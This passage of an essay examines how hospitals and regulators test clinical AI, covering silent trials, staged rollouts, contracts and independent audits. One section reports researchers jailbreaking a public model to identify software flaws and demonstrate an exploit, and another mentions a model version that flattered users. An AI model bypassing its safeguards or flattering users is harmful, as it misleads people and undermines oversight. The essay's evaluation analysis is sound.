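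Counting alerts matters because a model can have a high AUC and still produce mostly false alarms. Duke's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, had AUCs above 0.9 at the four outside emergency departments where Valan and colleagues tested it. Its positive predictive value, averaged across thresholds, was only about 18% to 25%.

A model that performs well on past cases can still fail on live ones. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting which infants have a blockage that makes a kidney swell. Its AUC fell from 0.90 before the silent trial to 0.50 during it, which is no better than guessing. The researchers found that the patients' ages had shifted, the mix of left and right kidneys had changed, and the images came in a new format. After they corrected for these problems, the AUC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of live cases. Without the silent trial, doctors could have received the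 faulty predictions.

A silent trial can also expose mistakes in the earlier test. *DEPLOYR*, which presents software for running models inside medical records, points out that researchers sometimes exclude patients from a test based on facts that nobody knew at the time of the prediction. For example, if a model scores patients on arrival, excluding everyone who went home within a day makes the test unrealistic, because nobody can tell on arrival who those patients will be.

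The condition may also be rarer among patients seen in live use than in the past cases used for testing. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes an early version that ran silently on 375 chest X-ray exams in May and June 2020. Patients got worse within four days after 10.1% of these exams, compared with 20.3% in the past-case test. Even if the model were equally accurate on both groups, a larger share of its alerts would be false in the live group, as with EchoGo Heart Failure in a clinic where few patients have the condition.

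### How many patients a silent trial needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of sepsis cases a model catches. If the true share is p and the trial includes n true cases, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is widest when p is one half. At that value, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 1.96² × 0.25/0.1², or about 96 true cases. If 7% of admissions involve sepsis, as at Michigan Medicine, the trial needs roughly 1,400 admissions.

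Michigan Medicine admitted about 120 patients a day during the period its researchers studied, so it would reach 1,400 patients in under two weeks. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would need about eight months. Specialist services can take months too. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that a silent trial on heart patients at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, took six months to cover 1,052 admissions. Halving the margin of error to five points would require four times as many patients.

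The software collects the scores automatically, so most of the work is deciding which patients had sepsis. If a clinician needed 15 minutes per record, 1,400 records would take 350 hours. A computer can apply a standard definition of sepsis first and leave only the doubtful records for clinicians. The clinicians should agree on the definition in advance and judge each record without seeing the model's score.

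Reviewing only the patients who triggered alerts would take less work, but it would reveal none of the misses. Adding a small sample of the other patients wouldn't help much. At Michigan's rates, about 250 of the 1,400 patients would trigger an alert, and the model would miss about 60 sepsis cases among the rest. A random sample of 200 unflagged records would contain about 11 of those 60. With so few missed cases, the hospital could conclude only that the model catches between a quarter and a half of all cases.

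A stopping rule can use the same arithmetic. Suppose the hospital wants a model that catches at least half of sepsis cases. With 96 true cases, it could stop if the model catches 38 or fewer, go ahead if it catches 58 or more, and extend the trial once for any number in between. Outside that middle range, the margin of error excludes one half. A model that catches a third of cases, as the first version of Epic's model did at Michigan, would fail this test more than nine times in ten. The hospital should also limit alerts per day, because otherwise a model could pass by flagging nearly everyone.

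During a silent trial, the model may correctly flag a patient without anyone acting on the alert, so the patient gets the same care as before. This is acceptable while no one knows whether the alerts are any good, but it is a reason not to run the trial for longer than necessary.

Hospitals use the term "silent trial" to mean different things. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals introduce and oversee AI, cites a 2026 study by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found wide differences in terminology and reporting and no formal guidance. If a supplier says its product passed a silent trial elsewhere, the buyer should ask how many true cases the trial included and who identified them.

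### Stanford's chat tool

*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged rollout at Stanford's hospitals. Stanford built the tool, ChatEHR, using language models from outside developers. Staff can ask it questions about a patient's full medical record.

In 2024 the team tried language models on two fixed tasks. In one clinic, three doctors received summaries of 29 patients' histories, and two-thirds of the summaries were usable. In the other trial, six nurses judged draft reports on their shifts, and only one in eight was usable. Although the same hospital ran both trials, a good result on one task was a poor guide to the result on the other.

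ChatEHR started with 15 users in January 2025 and had about 150 by June. The team then analysed 447 summaries that ChatEHR generated in July and estimated that they contained an average of 2.49 claims each that the patient's record did not support. Many of the errors were in numbers, such as lab results, or in the order of events. Hospital leaders reviewed the pilot's findings in August and approved a wider release. On September 9, the team opened the tool to about 7,000 doctors and other clinicians, who were asked to watch a video that told them to verify the tool's answers.

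By the time of the paper, 1,075 people had completed the training and used the tool routinely. In 719 summaries from September to December, the average was 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. The error rate in the pilot was therefore quite a good predictor of the rate among seven times as many users.

The average of two or three unsupported claims per summary does not show how serious the claims are or how often doctors catch them, and whether that rate is acceptable depends on both. In their account of the approval, Shah and colleagues also give no error rate that would have stopped the release. They were more specific about a separate tool that looks for infections after surgery. Because that tool is meant to miss as few infections as possible, the team set a target of only 10% for the share of flagged patients whose infection a reviewer confirms.

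Users' ratings would have been a poor substitute for checking the summaries. Only about 5% of users gave feedback, and two-thirds of it was positive.

A model's accuracy becomes harder to measure once staff can see its output, because they may treat the patients it flags and prevent what it predicted. But only then can a hospital learn whether the system helps anyone. For alerts with a fixed threshold, *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing patients who score just above the threshold, and so trigger an alert, with those who score just below it. The two groups are otherwise nearly alike, so if the first does better, the alerts are probably the reason.

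### Pilots that become permanent

A pilot can turn into ordinary use without anyone deciding it should. Staff come to rely on the tool, the people who set it up move on to other work, and switching it off starts to look riskier than keeping it. Microsoft's government cloud became harder to refuse in this way because agencies were already using it during its review.

Even Stanford's pilot had no clear end. Shah and colleagues write that it concluded in June, but clinicians had 1,137 conversations with the tool in July, before leaders had approved the wider release. This did no obvious harm, and the July records gave the leaders better evidence. But at a hospital without a decision scheduled for August, the pilot could have continued for years.

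To prevent this, a hospital can set a date on which access ends unless a named person signs a decision to continue. That person should receive the results beforehand, along with the hospital's original written list of results that would justify stopping. Monitoring needs a similar arrangement. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many papers that call for clear ownership and a way to retire models, but little direct evidence of how hospitals handle either.

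### What to repeat when the model changes

A hospital can't repeat every stage for every update. A sensible rule is to go back to the earliest stage whose result the update could have made out of date, and to repeat more of the later stages when an unnoticed error could do serious harm. The table applies this rule.

| What changed | Users can easily spot and fix errors | An unnoticed error could seriously harm someone |
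|---|---|---|
| Appearance only | Nothing | Check that a few past cases give the same output |
| Threshold, prompt or other setting | Rerun a sample of past cases | Rerun all past cases, then review the first weeks of use |
| New model for the same task | Rerun all past cases | Past cases, silent trial and limited use |
| New source of data, such as web search or another scanner | Try it with a few users | Past cases where possible, then silent trial and limited use |
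| New task or new group of patients | All stages, but short ones | All stages in full |

If a supplier won't say what it changed, the hospital should assume that the model is new.

Some of these changes come from the hospital rather than the supplier. The kidney model failed partly because of a new image format, which no supplier's notice would have covered. Stanford reruns its tests for each fixed-task tool whenever a developer updates or withdraws the underlying model. It also periodically extracts some of the test patients' records again to check whether the data have changed.

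Repeating a silent trial can take much less of clinicians' time than the first one if the old and new versions run on the same patients. To learn which version catches more cases, clinicians have to review only the patients whom one version flagged and the other did not. If the versions disagree about 120 of 1,400 patients, the review takes 30 hours at 15 minutes per record, while reviewing all 1,400 would take 350 hours.

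### What the contract has to allow

A buyer can't introduce a system in stages if the supplier can replace the model without notice. The contract needs to fix the model version and require notice of any change, with a notice period longer than the test. Thirty days could be enough for a hospital of Michigan's size to run a silent trial and review the disagreements, but not for one that needs eight months to see 96 sepsis cases. A small hospital would have to rely on stored cases or pool its results with other hospitals.

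The buyer also needs the right to test a new version. The supplier should make it available while the old one still runs, let the buyer hide the new version's output from staff, and let the buyer share the test results with other customers. If a new version falls below the agreed minimum, the buyer needs the right to leave without penalty and take its data. Large suppliers may refuse to negotiate these terms with one clinic, but a purchasing agency or a group of hospitals has more bargaining power.

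A contract can't guarantee that a model will remain available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes how Anthropic cut off all customers' access to two new models on June 12, 2026, after a US government order. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back in late June, but Fable 5 did not return until July 1. A customer that had already moved important work to either model needed another model or staff who could do the work themselves.

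### Whether a good record can shorten the stages

A developer with a good record might reasonably ask a hospital to skip some of this. Suppose 90% of systems that work pass a local test, as do 20% of those that don't. If the committee starts out 83% sure that the system works, a failed test lowers that to 38%, so the test can still change its decision. After a failed test, the committee would still think the system more likely than not to work only if it had started out more than 89% sure. Few records justify that much confidence in a new product, and better-than-even odds are too low a standard where a mistake could kill someone.

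A record is more useful for deciding how long each stage should last. If a developer's last four versions all performed as it predicted on the hospital's patients, the hospital could accept a wider margin of error in the fifth silent trial, or start limited use in four wards instead of one. It has less reason to do so for a developer that is merely famous, because fame provides no information about the hospital's own patients. A large hospital also gains little by skipping a silent trial that takes two weeks.

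### Anthropic's staged release of Claude Mythos

AI developers release some models in stages too, though often to prevent misuse rather than to show buyers how well the product works. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and mentions more than 40 other organisations.

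Outsiders could check only part of what Anthropic said about the model. Anthropic published details of some flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others it published hashes, short codes computed from a document that let Anthropic prove later what the document said without revealing it now. The AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran one outside test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

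In late May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives more detail on open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. They found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were high or critical. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations.

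The security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But that secrecy left other companies unable to judge most of the results for themselves.

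Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached a more mixed conclusion. It combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws was much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations were 262% above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use, so the rise may reflect more searching. The model found only one minor flaw in curl, which had already been heavily checked. Schneier was therefore partly right about finding flaws, but the public evidence shows a real advance in exploiting them.

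Epoch AI also found that two versions shared the name Mythos Preview. The early version scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the one that partners received in April was much stronger. Some people who said that Mythos was nothing special were looking at results for a version that no partner was using.

About five months into the project, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger of flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 2,736 of 26,153 claimed findings had reached the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's own figures from May had already shown that the model overstated severity. A company planning to use such a model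 would need to know this before deciding how many people to assign to its reports.

### The general release in June

In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. Eighteen days later, on June 9, it released Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is for selected organisations and has fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 passes some requests on sensitive topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happens in less than 5% of sessions.

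Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. This was the main public evidence for moving from restricted access to general release. The general release let anyone try to get past the safeguards, which few people could do before.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using either model. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended the models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the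 researchers had got past a safeguard but had obtained nothing that other models could not provide.

Nobody had agreed in advance on what kind of failure should stop the release. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, and how easy it is to use and to find. The government lifted the order on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

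A developer's stages protect a buyer only if the developer shares the results of each stage and those results concern the product the buyer will get. The restricted stage produced evidence about finding and exploiting flaws, but Fable 5 blocks much of that work. According to its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still limits even the November version to vetted organisations. A hospital that wants help with medical notes could learn almost nothing from either stage about how accurate the notes would be.

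Fable 5 also changed while it was unavailable. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. A software company that had tested Fable 5 on its own code in June would have had to rerun those tests in July, even though the name hadn't changed.

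## Requiring independent evaluation

A hospital that introduces a system in stages does its own testing, and the next hospital to buy the same product has to repeat much of the work. A small clinic may do no testing at all. A law or purchasing rule could instead require an evaluation by an independent body that neither sells nor buys the system, with findings that the seller cannot suppress.

A rule requiring independent evaluation helps only if a bad product can fail. Supply Ontario and FedRAMP both had rules, and both approved products despite unfavourable findings. Details that are easy to overlook when drafting a rule determine whether the outcome depends on evidence or on the supplier's reputation.

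### What a rule has to settle

Developers usually choose and pay their evaluators, as Microsoft did with the assessors of its government cloud. Even if every evaluator is honest, choosing among them can distort the results. If each evaluator has a 20% chance of passing a bad product by mistake, a developer that hires three and publishes only the best result has a 49% chance of a pass (1 − 0.8³).

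*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. It also recommends that auditors disclose financial ties and that staff observe a waiting period before moving between auditors and developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. A regulator could get much of the same benefit by assigning an evaluator from a list and charging the developer a fixed fee, so that the developer could not reward a favourable result with more work.

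The evaluator also needs to run the system itself. Ontario's scribe suppliers ran the test recordings on their own computers, so nobody else could tell how many attempts they had made. Running the system is enough to measure how often its answers are right, but the evaluator needs internal documents and staff interviews to find out whether the test questions were in the training data or who can read customers' files. If the developer doesn't supply what the evaluator needs, that should count against the product. FedRAMP did the opposite when it approved Microsoft's service without receiving the diagrams it had asked for.

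The rule has to specify which version and which settings the evaluator tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same model can behave differently when its instructions, filters or available tools change. Adding web search to Veterans Affairs' Copilot Chat was one such change. An evaluation should record all these settings, and the supplier should have to sell the product with the same ones.

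Publication matters because other buyers can't use results they never see. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, private suppliers use AI to help decide whether the public insurer will pay for certain treatments. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary citing records the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit, reports that in the first three months the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI suppliers. The problems included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials, and the agency did not tell the public about them.

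In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the overall approval rate to 84%. Some of these later approvals may not mean the AI made an error, since a system can be set up to pass doubtful cases to a person. But another insurer considering the same supplier would want to know about them, particularly as the suppliers earn part of their pay from savings on denials.

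A model can change the day after it is tested, so a fixed validity period, though simple, can leave an outdated result in force. Brundage and colleagues suggest stating the assumptions behind each finding and having the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. They would combine periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, with new tests after a release or serious incident.

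Finally, a failed evaluation needs a consequence, which New York's bias audits lack. The simplest is to bar the supplier from selling the product for that use until it passes a new test on new cases. Existing customers are a harder problem because suddenly withdrawing a product can also do harm, as FedRAMP's reviewers found. A rule can reduce this problem by limiting the number of customers until the first evaluation is complete, and by setting a date by which existing customers must stop using a product that fails.

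### What one score hides

Even an honest evaluation can mislead buyers if it reports only one score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., November 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

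Two very different models can each score 97% on a single run of a 100-question test. One always gets the same three questions wrong, while the other has a 3% chance of getting any given question wrong. If a tester asks every question ten times, the first model gets 97 questions right all ten times, but the second does so on only about 74 (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74).

The difference affects how a hospital should use the model. The hospital can learn where the first model fails and avoid using it there, but repeating a question will not correct the errors. The second model can fail on any question, though asking twice and comparing the answers will expose many of its mistakes. Real models fall somewhere in between, and the drop to 86% shows that many of their errors appear on some attempts and not others.

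The researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so the 86% is not an estimate of how reliable these models are in ordinary work. A buyer of a text-only tool might see a smaller drop, because problems with seeing images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But Kelly and colleagues are right that an ordinary benchmark measures a model at its best, and that a buyer whose patients could be harmed needs to know how badly it can perform.

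A rule could require evaluators to ask each question several times, reword some of them, and report how many the system always gets right. For questions with definite answers, this takes little more than computer time. With medical notes, clinicians have to read every attempt, so evaluators might repeat only a sample of the cases.

### Disclosure and guidance in US health care

From January 2025 until this month, the US federal office that runs certification for health record software, known as ONC, required suppliers of certified software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive model they offered with it. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) gives examples of these facts, including who developed and funded the model, its intended use, which uses are out of scope, and what data the developer used to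 train and test it. The list also covers how the developer validated the model and how well it performs.

The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label. The comparison is apt, but the supplier wrote this label, and ONC did not require anyone to test the model. A label for Epic's first sepsis model could have shown Epic's own accuracy figures. It might still have helped a careful purchasing committee by prompting it to ask how Epic defined sepsis.

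ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, the proposed rule known as HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and ended the labels. The final rule came out on October 26, 2026. Landi (2026) reports in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that ONC removed only 14 criteria but still dropped the labels and a requirement that suppliers manage the risks of their predictive models. Both end on December 28.

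ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports an estimated saving of $1.55 billion for the whole rule, which does not show how much the labels cost.

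ONC is probably right that clinicians have no time to read about training data during a night shift. But a large majority of the public comments opposed removing the labels, and some pointed out that the labels' real readers were the hospital committees that buy AI tools and check their safety. The argument about the FDA is weaker still, because many of these tools fall outside its device rules. From December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 facts will have to ask for them in its contract, as *Nonalgorithmic* recommends. A large hospital group has the bargaining power to insist on this, but a rural hospital may not.

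In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. Under the guidance, a hospital should ask the supplier of an AI tool how it tested the tool, for which biases, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the hospital's own patients. After the purchase, the hospital should keep checking the tool, most often where it influences decisions about care, and report safety problems confidentially to an outside body.

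These are good questions, but the guidance does not set a result that a tool must achieve, and it is explicitly not meant to validate the tools. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification for health care organisations, according to 24x7's *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use AI Healthcare Certification*. A certified hospital may still use a poor model, and patients or other hospitals could easily mistake the certificate for evidence about the model.

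The Health AI Partnership, a network of US health care organisations, has a framework for what suppliers disclose to buyers. Asking every supplier the same questions saves both sides time and makes products easier to compare. But the answers are still the supplier's own statements and, like Ontario's declarations, are much stronger evidence if the buyer asks for the test reports behind them.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) recommends retesting a tool after updates and offers a shorter set of questions for small and rural organisations. It also ranks tools by the harm they could do. Decision support that leaves the final decision to a clinician counts as only medium impact, on the assumption that people will catch the errors. That assumption is reasonable for a tool that drafts a referral letter but less so for a sepsis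 model, because staff don't see the cases the model misses.

### Testing institutes and the EU's rules

Government institutes come closest to independent evaluation of general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US government's CAISI test the models themselves and don't depend on fees from developers. CAISI could test DeepSeek's models without permission because anyone can download them. But an institute generally needs the developer's cooperation to test a model that is not yet public. The institutes also concentrate on security and dangerous abilities, so a hospital learns little from them about how well a model writes medical notes.

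The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. For the most capable models, developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to evaluate the model, to have qualified outsiders evaluate it too in most cases, and to document how they manage risks. The developer picks the outsiders, and its full report goes to the EU's AI Office, not to customers.

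The Act has separate rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring. Suppliers will have to test their systems for accuracy, document the results and maintain a process for managing risks. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone these rules from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that other safety laws already cover, the rules will apply from August 2028. For most of the listed uses, the supplier will assess its own system and declare that it complies. The EU will therefore require evidence about the system itself, which is more than New York City requires, but it will often rely on the supplier's own assessment of that evidence.

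### Audits of frontier developers

American states have started with the companies that build the most capable models. Developers mostly assess and report on themselves under laws in California and New York, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). The Illinois law of July 2026 is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year.

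According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audits begin in January 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, much of which concerns how the company assesses catastrophic risks, protects its systems and governs itself. A clean audit will therefore be evidence about procedures, not about how well a model does a customer's work. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. The law's requirements for publishing audit results may worry a developer more than the fine.

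Other states are deciding who may carry out such audits. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised on some of the bills, describes two California laws from 2026. One starts work on standards for auditors, and the other creates a public registry and bars anyone not on it from auditing AI. Virginia has told a legislative commission to study licensing.

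Brundage and colleagues propose the most detailed scheme, with four AI Assurance Levels that describe how sure an auditor can be of its conclusions. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, and several of the paper's other contributors work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain business from the scheme.

At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor looks mainly at particular systems and relies heavily on what the company provides. They recommend this as a minimum for frontier AI in general. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information and a review of the whole company. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to matter, but nobody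 yet knows how to do an audit at level 3 or 4.

An auditor who examines only a developer's best-known chatbot might find it well controlled and miss a riskier version that the company built for one customer or uses internally. A secure public service also offers little protection if thieves can copy the model from a poorly guarded research server. Regulators and insurers therefore have good reason to look at whole companies. A hospital mainly needs to know about the particular system it plans to use, and a company's general procedures don't guarantee that every product is sound. OpenAI's testing procedures, for example, did not stop it from releasing the version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

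The table compares what each scheme provides evidence about as of December 2026.

| Scheme | Status | Who does the checking | What the evidence is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary | The hospital | The hospital's procedures, and the system if the hospital tests it |
| Health AI Partnership framework | Voluntary | The supplier answers questions | The system, in the supplier's words |
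| ONC's disclosure rule | Ends December 28, 2026 | The supplier | The system, and the supplier's risk management |
| Government testing institutes | Mostly by agreement with developers | The government | The system |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way to meet legal duties | The developer, usually with outsiders | Both the system and the developer's procedures |
| EU high-risk rules | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Usually the supplier | Both |
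| Illinois law | Audits from January 2028 | An auditor the developer hires | The developer's procedures |
| AI Assurance Levels | Proposal | An independent auditor | Both, with more about the company at higher levels |

None of these schemes requires a body that the seller neither chooses nor pays to test the system on the buyer's kind of work before the sale. Evidence about procedures is still useful, and it usually goes out of date more slowly than evidence about a model. But a buyer who treats a company's clean audit as proof that its latest product works is still relying on reputation, though a better-informed one.

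### Small suppliers

The usual objection to mandatory evaluation is that it favours big companies. If an evaluation costs $200,000, a supplier with 500 customers pays $400 per customer, while one with ten pays $20,000. Some small suppliers would leave the market, and the famous suppliers that the rule was supposed to test would face less competition.

Illinois spares small developers the cost of evaluation by exempting those below its revenue threshold. That makes sense for catastrophic risks if only large companies can build the most dangerous models, but it would be a mistake for hospital software. A start-up's faulty sepsis model can miss as large a share of a hospital's sepsis cases as Epic's can. It would be better to charge suppliers in proportion to their sales and use the money to pay for everyone's tests. Evaluators can also test many products on one set of cases, which spreads the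 cost of preparing the cases.

A small supplier also loses when AI systems go untested, because buyers have little to judge by except the supplier's name. In von Wedel and Hagist's experiment, the radiologists knew how good each tool was and cared little about what kind of company sold it. For an unknown company with a good product, a cheap and credible test may be the best way to compete with a famous one.

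### New versions and local conditions

Developers may replace a model before its evaluation is finished. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. An annual audit looks slow for a product like Copilot, which switched its preferred model twice in about two months.

For questions with definite answers, an evaluator can keep a secret set of test cases and rerun them within hours on each new version. It should replace some of the cases regularly so that developers cannot train on them. A rule could require this test before a supplier switches customers to a new version, with a fuller evaluation to follow if the results have changed by more than an agreed amount. This would delay some improvements by a few days, which would be acceptable for a hospital tool but hard to justify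 for a program that tidies up spreadsheets. Security fixes would need to be released first and tested afterwards.

A result from one place may also fail to hold in another. Epic's first sepsis model did much better at some hospitals than at others in the same network, so a single national score would have misled some of them. This is a good reason not to let a national evaluation replace local tests. The evaluation is still useful, because a product that does badly at every test site is unlikely to do well at the next one, and rejecting it early saves hundreds of hospitals from having to test it themselves.

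Evaluators can make their results easier to apply elsewhere by testing at several different sites and publishing each site's result with a description of its patients. A small hospital could then look at the result from the site most like itself and run a short check on its own records. If results vary widely between sites, the hospital needs a more thorough local test.

### Evaluators with reputations of their own

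Buyers could also end up trusting a famous evaluator the way they used to trust a famous developer. Political arguments about evaluators have already begun. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about the dangers of AI. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, describes wider doubts about evaluators' science and independence, as OpenAI and Anthropic give them more work.

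The Transparency Coalition argues that auditors have strong reasons to protect their reputations, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving Enron's books. The example also supports the opposite conclusion, because Andersen was one of the most respected firms in its field and its name reassured investors until Enron failed. In Klein and Leffler's terms, a reputation keeps a seller honest only if customers discover the cheating. Enron's bankruptcy made Andersen's failure obvious, but nobody may ever notice that an evaluator passed a model that overlooks sick patients.

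A good rule would let outsiders check an evaluator's measurements, since its political views or friendships don't show that the measurements are wrong. Evaluators should publish their methods and enough of the results for others to find mistakes. A second evaluator should repeat a random sample of the tests. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to oversee auditors and withdraw their accreditation if necessary.

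That body could test the evaluators by giving them systems in which it has planted faults. An evaluator that finds nine out of ten has shown that it can do the job, but a distinguished staff is not enough if it finds only three. The planted faults would need to resemble real ones, and the evaluators should not know which systems contain them.

### Lighter rules for developers with good records

If a developer's products keep passing, it is reasonable to ask whether each new one needs the full test. From 2017 to 2022, the FDA ran a pilot with nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, to see whether software developers with excellent internal practices could go through a lighter review. It concluded that it could not run such a programme under existing law. Even if the law had allowed it, a developer's good practices would not have guaranteed a good product.

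A string of passes is also weaker evidence than it seems. If five of a developer's products pass in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is still 45%. Bringing that limit below 10% takes 29 passes in a row, and few developers have released 29 comparable products.

A better basis for lighter rules is the accuracy of the developer's own figures. Each independent test shows how far the developer's prediction was from the measured result, so even a few are informative. Epic's own figures were close to the outside average for two of the five tools that Patel and colleagues compared, and far too high for the other three. That record would not justify lighter rules for Epic's models as a group, though it might help the case for its deterioration index. A regulator could require close predictions for several successive versions of a product on the same task, all checked by evaluators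 the developer did not choose.

The EU's code of practice allows something similar. A developer can do without outside evaluators if it can show, partly through benchmark comparisons, that its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. This is sensible because the exemption depends on how similar the models are rather than on who made them, but it has the weakness that the developer makes the comparison.

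A developer that qualifies could run most of the tests itself while an evaluator repeated a random quarter of them. These spot checks would usually catch a developer that often exaggerates, since ten inflated results would all escape only about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰). But if the evaluator checked only one version in four, it would miss a single bad version 75% of the time. Where one bad version could kill patients, the evaluator should therefore test every version, though it could use fewer cases if the developer has a good record. For low-risk office tools, checking one version in four is probably enough, as long as any developer that fails a check goes back to full testing.
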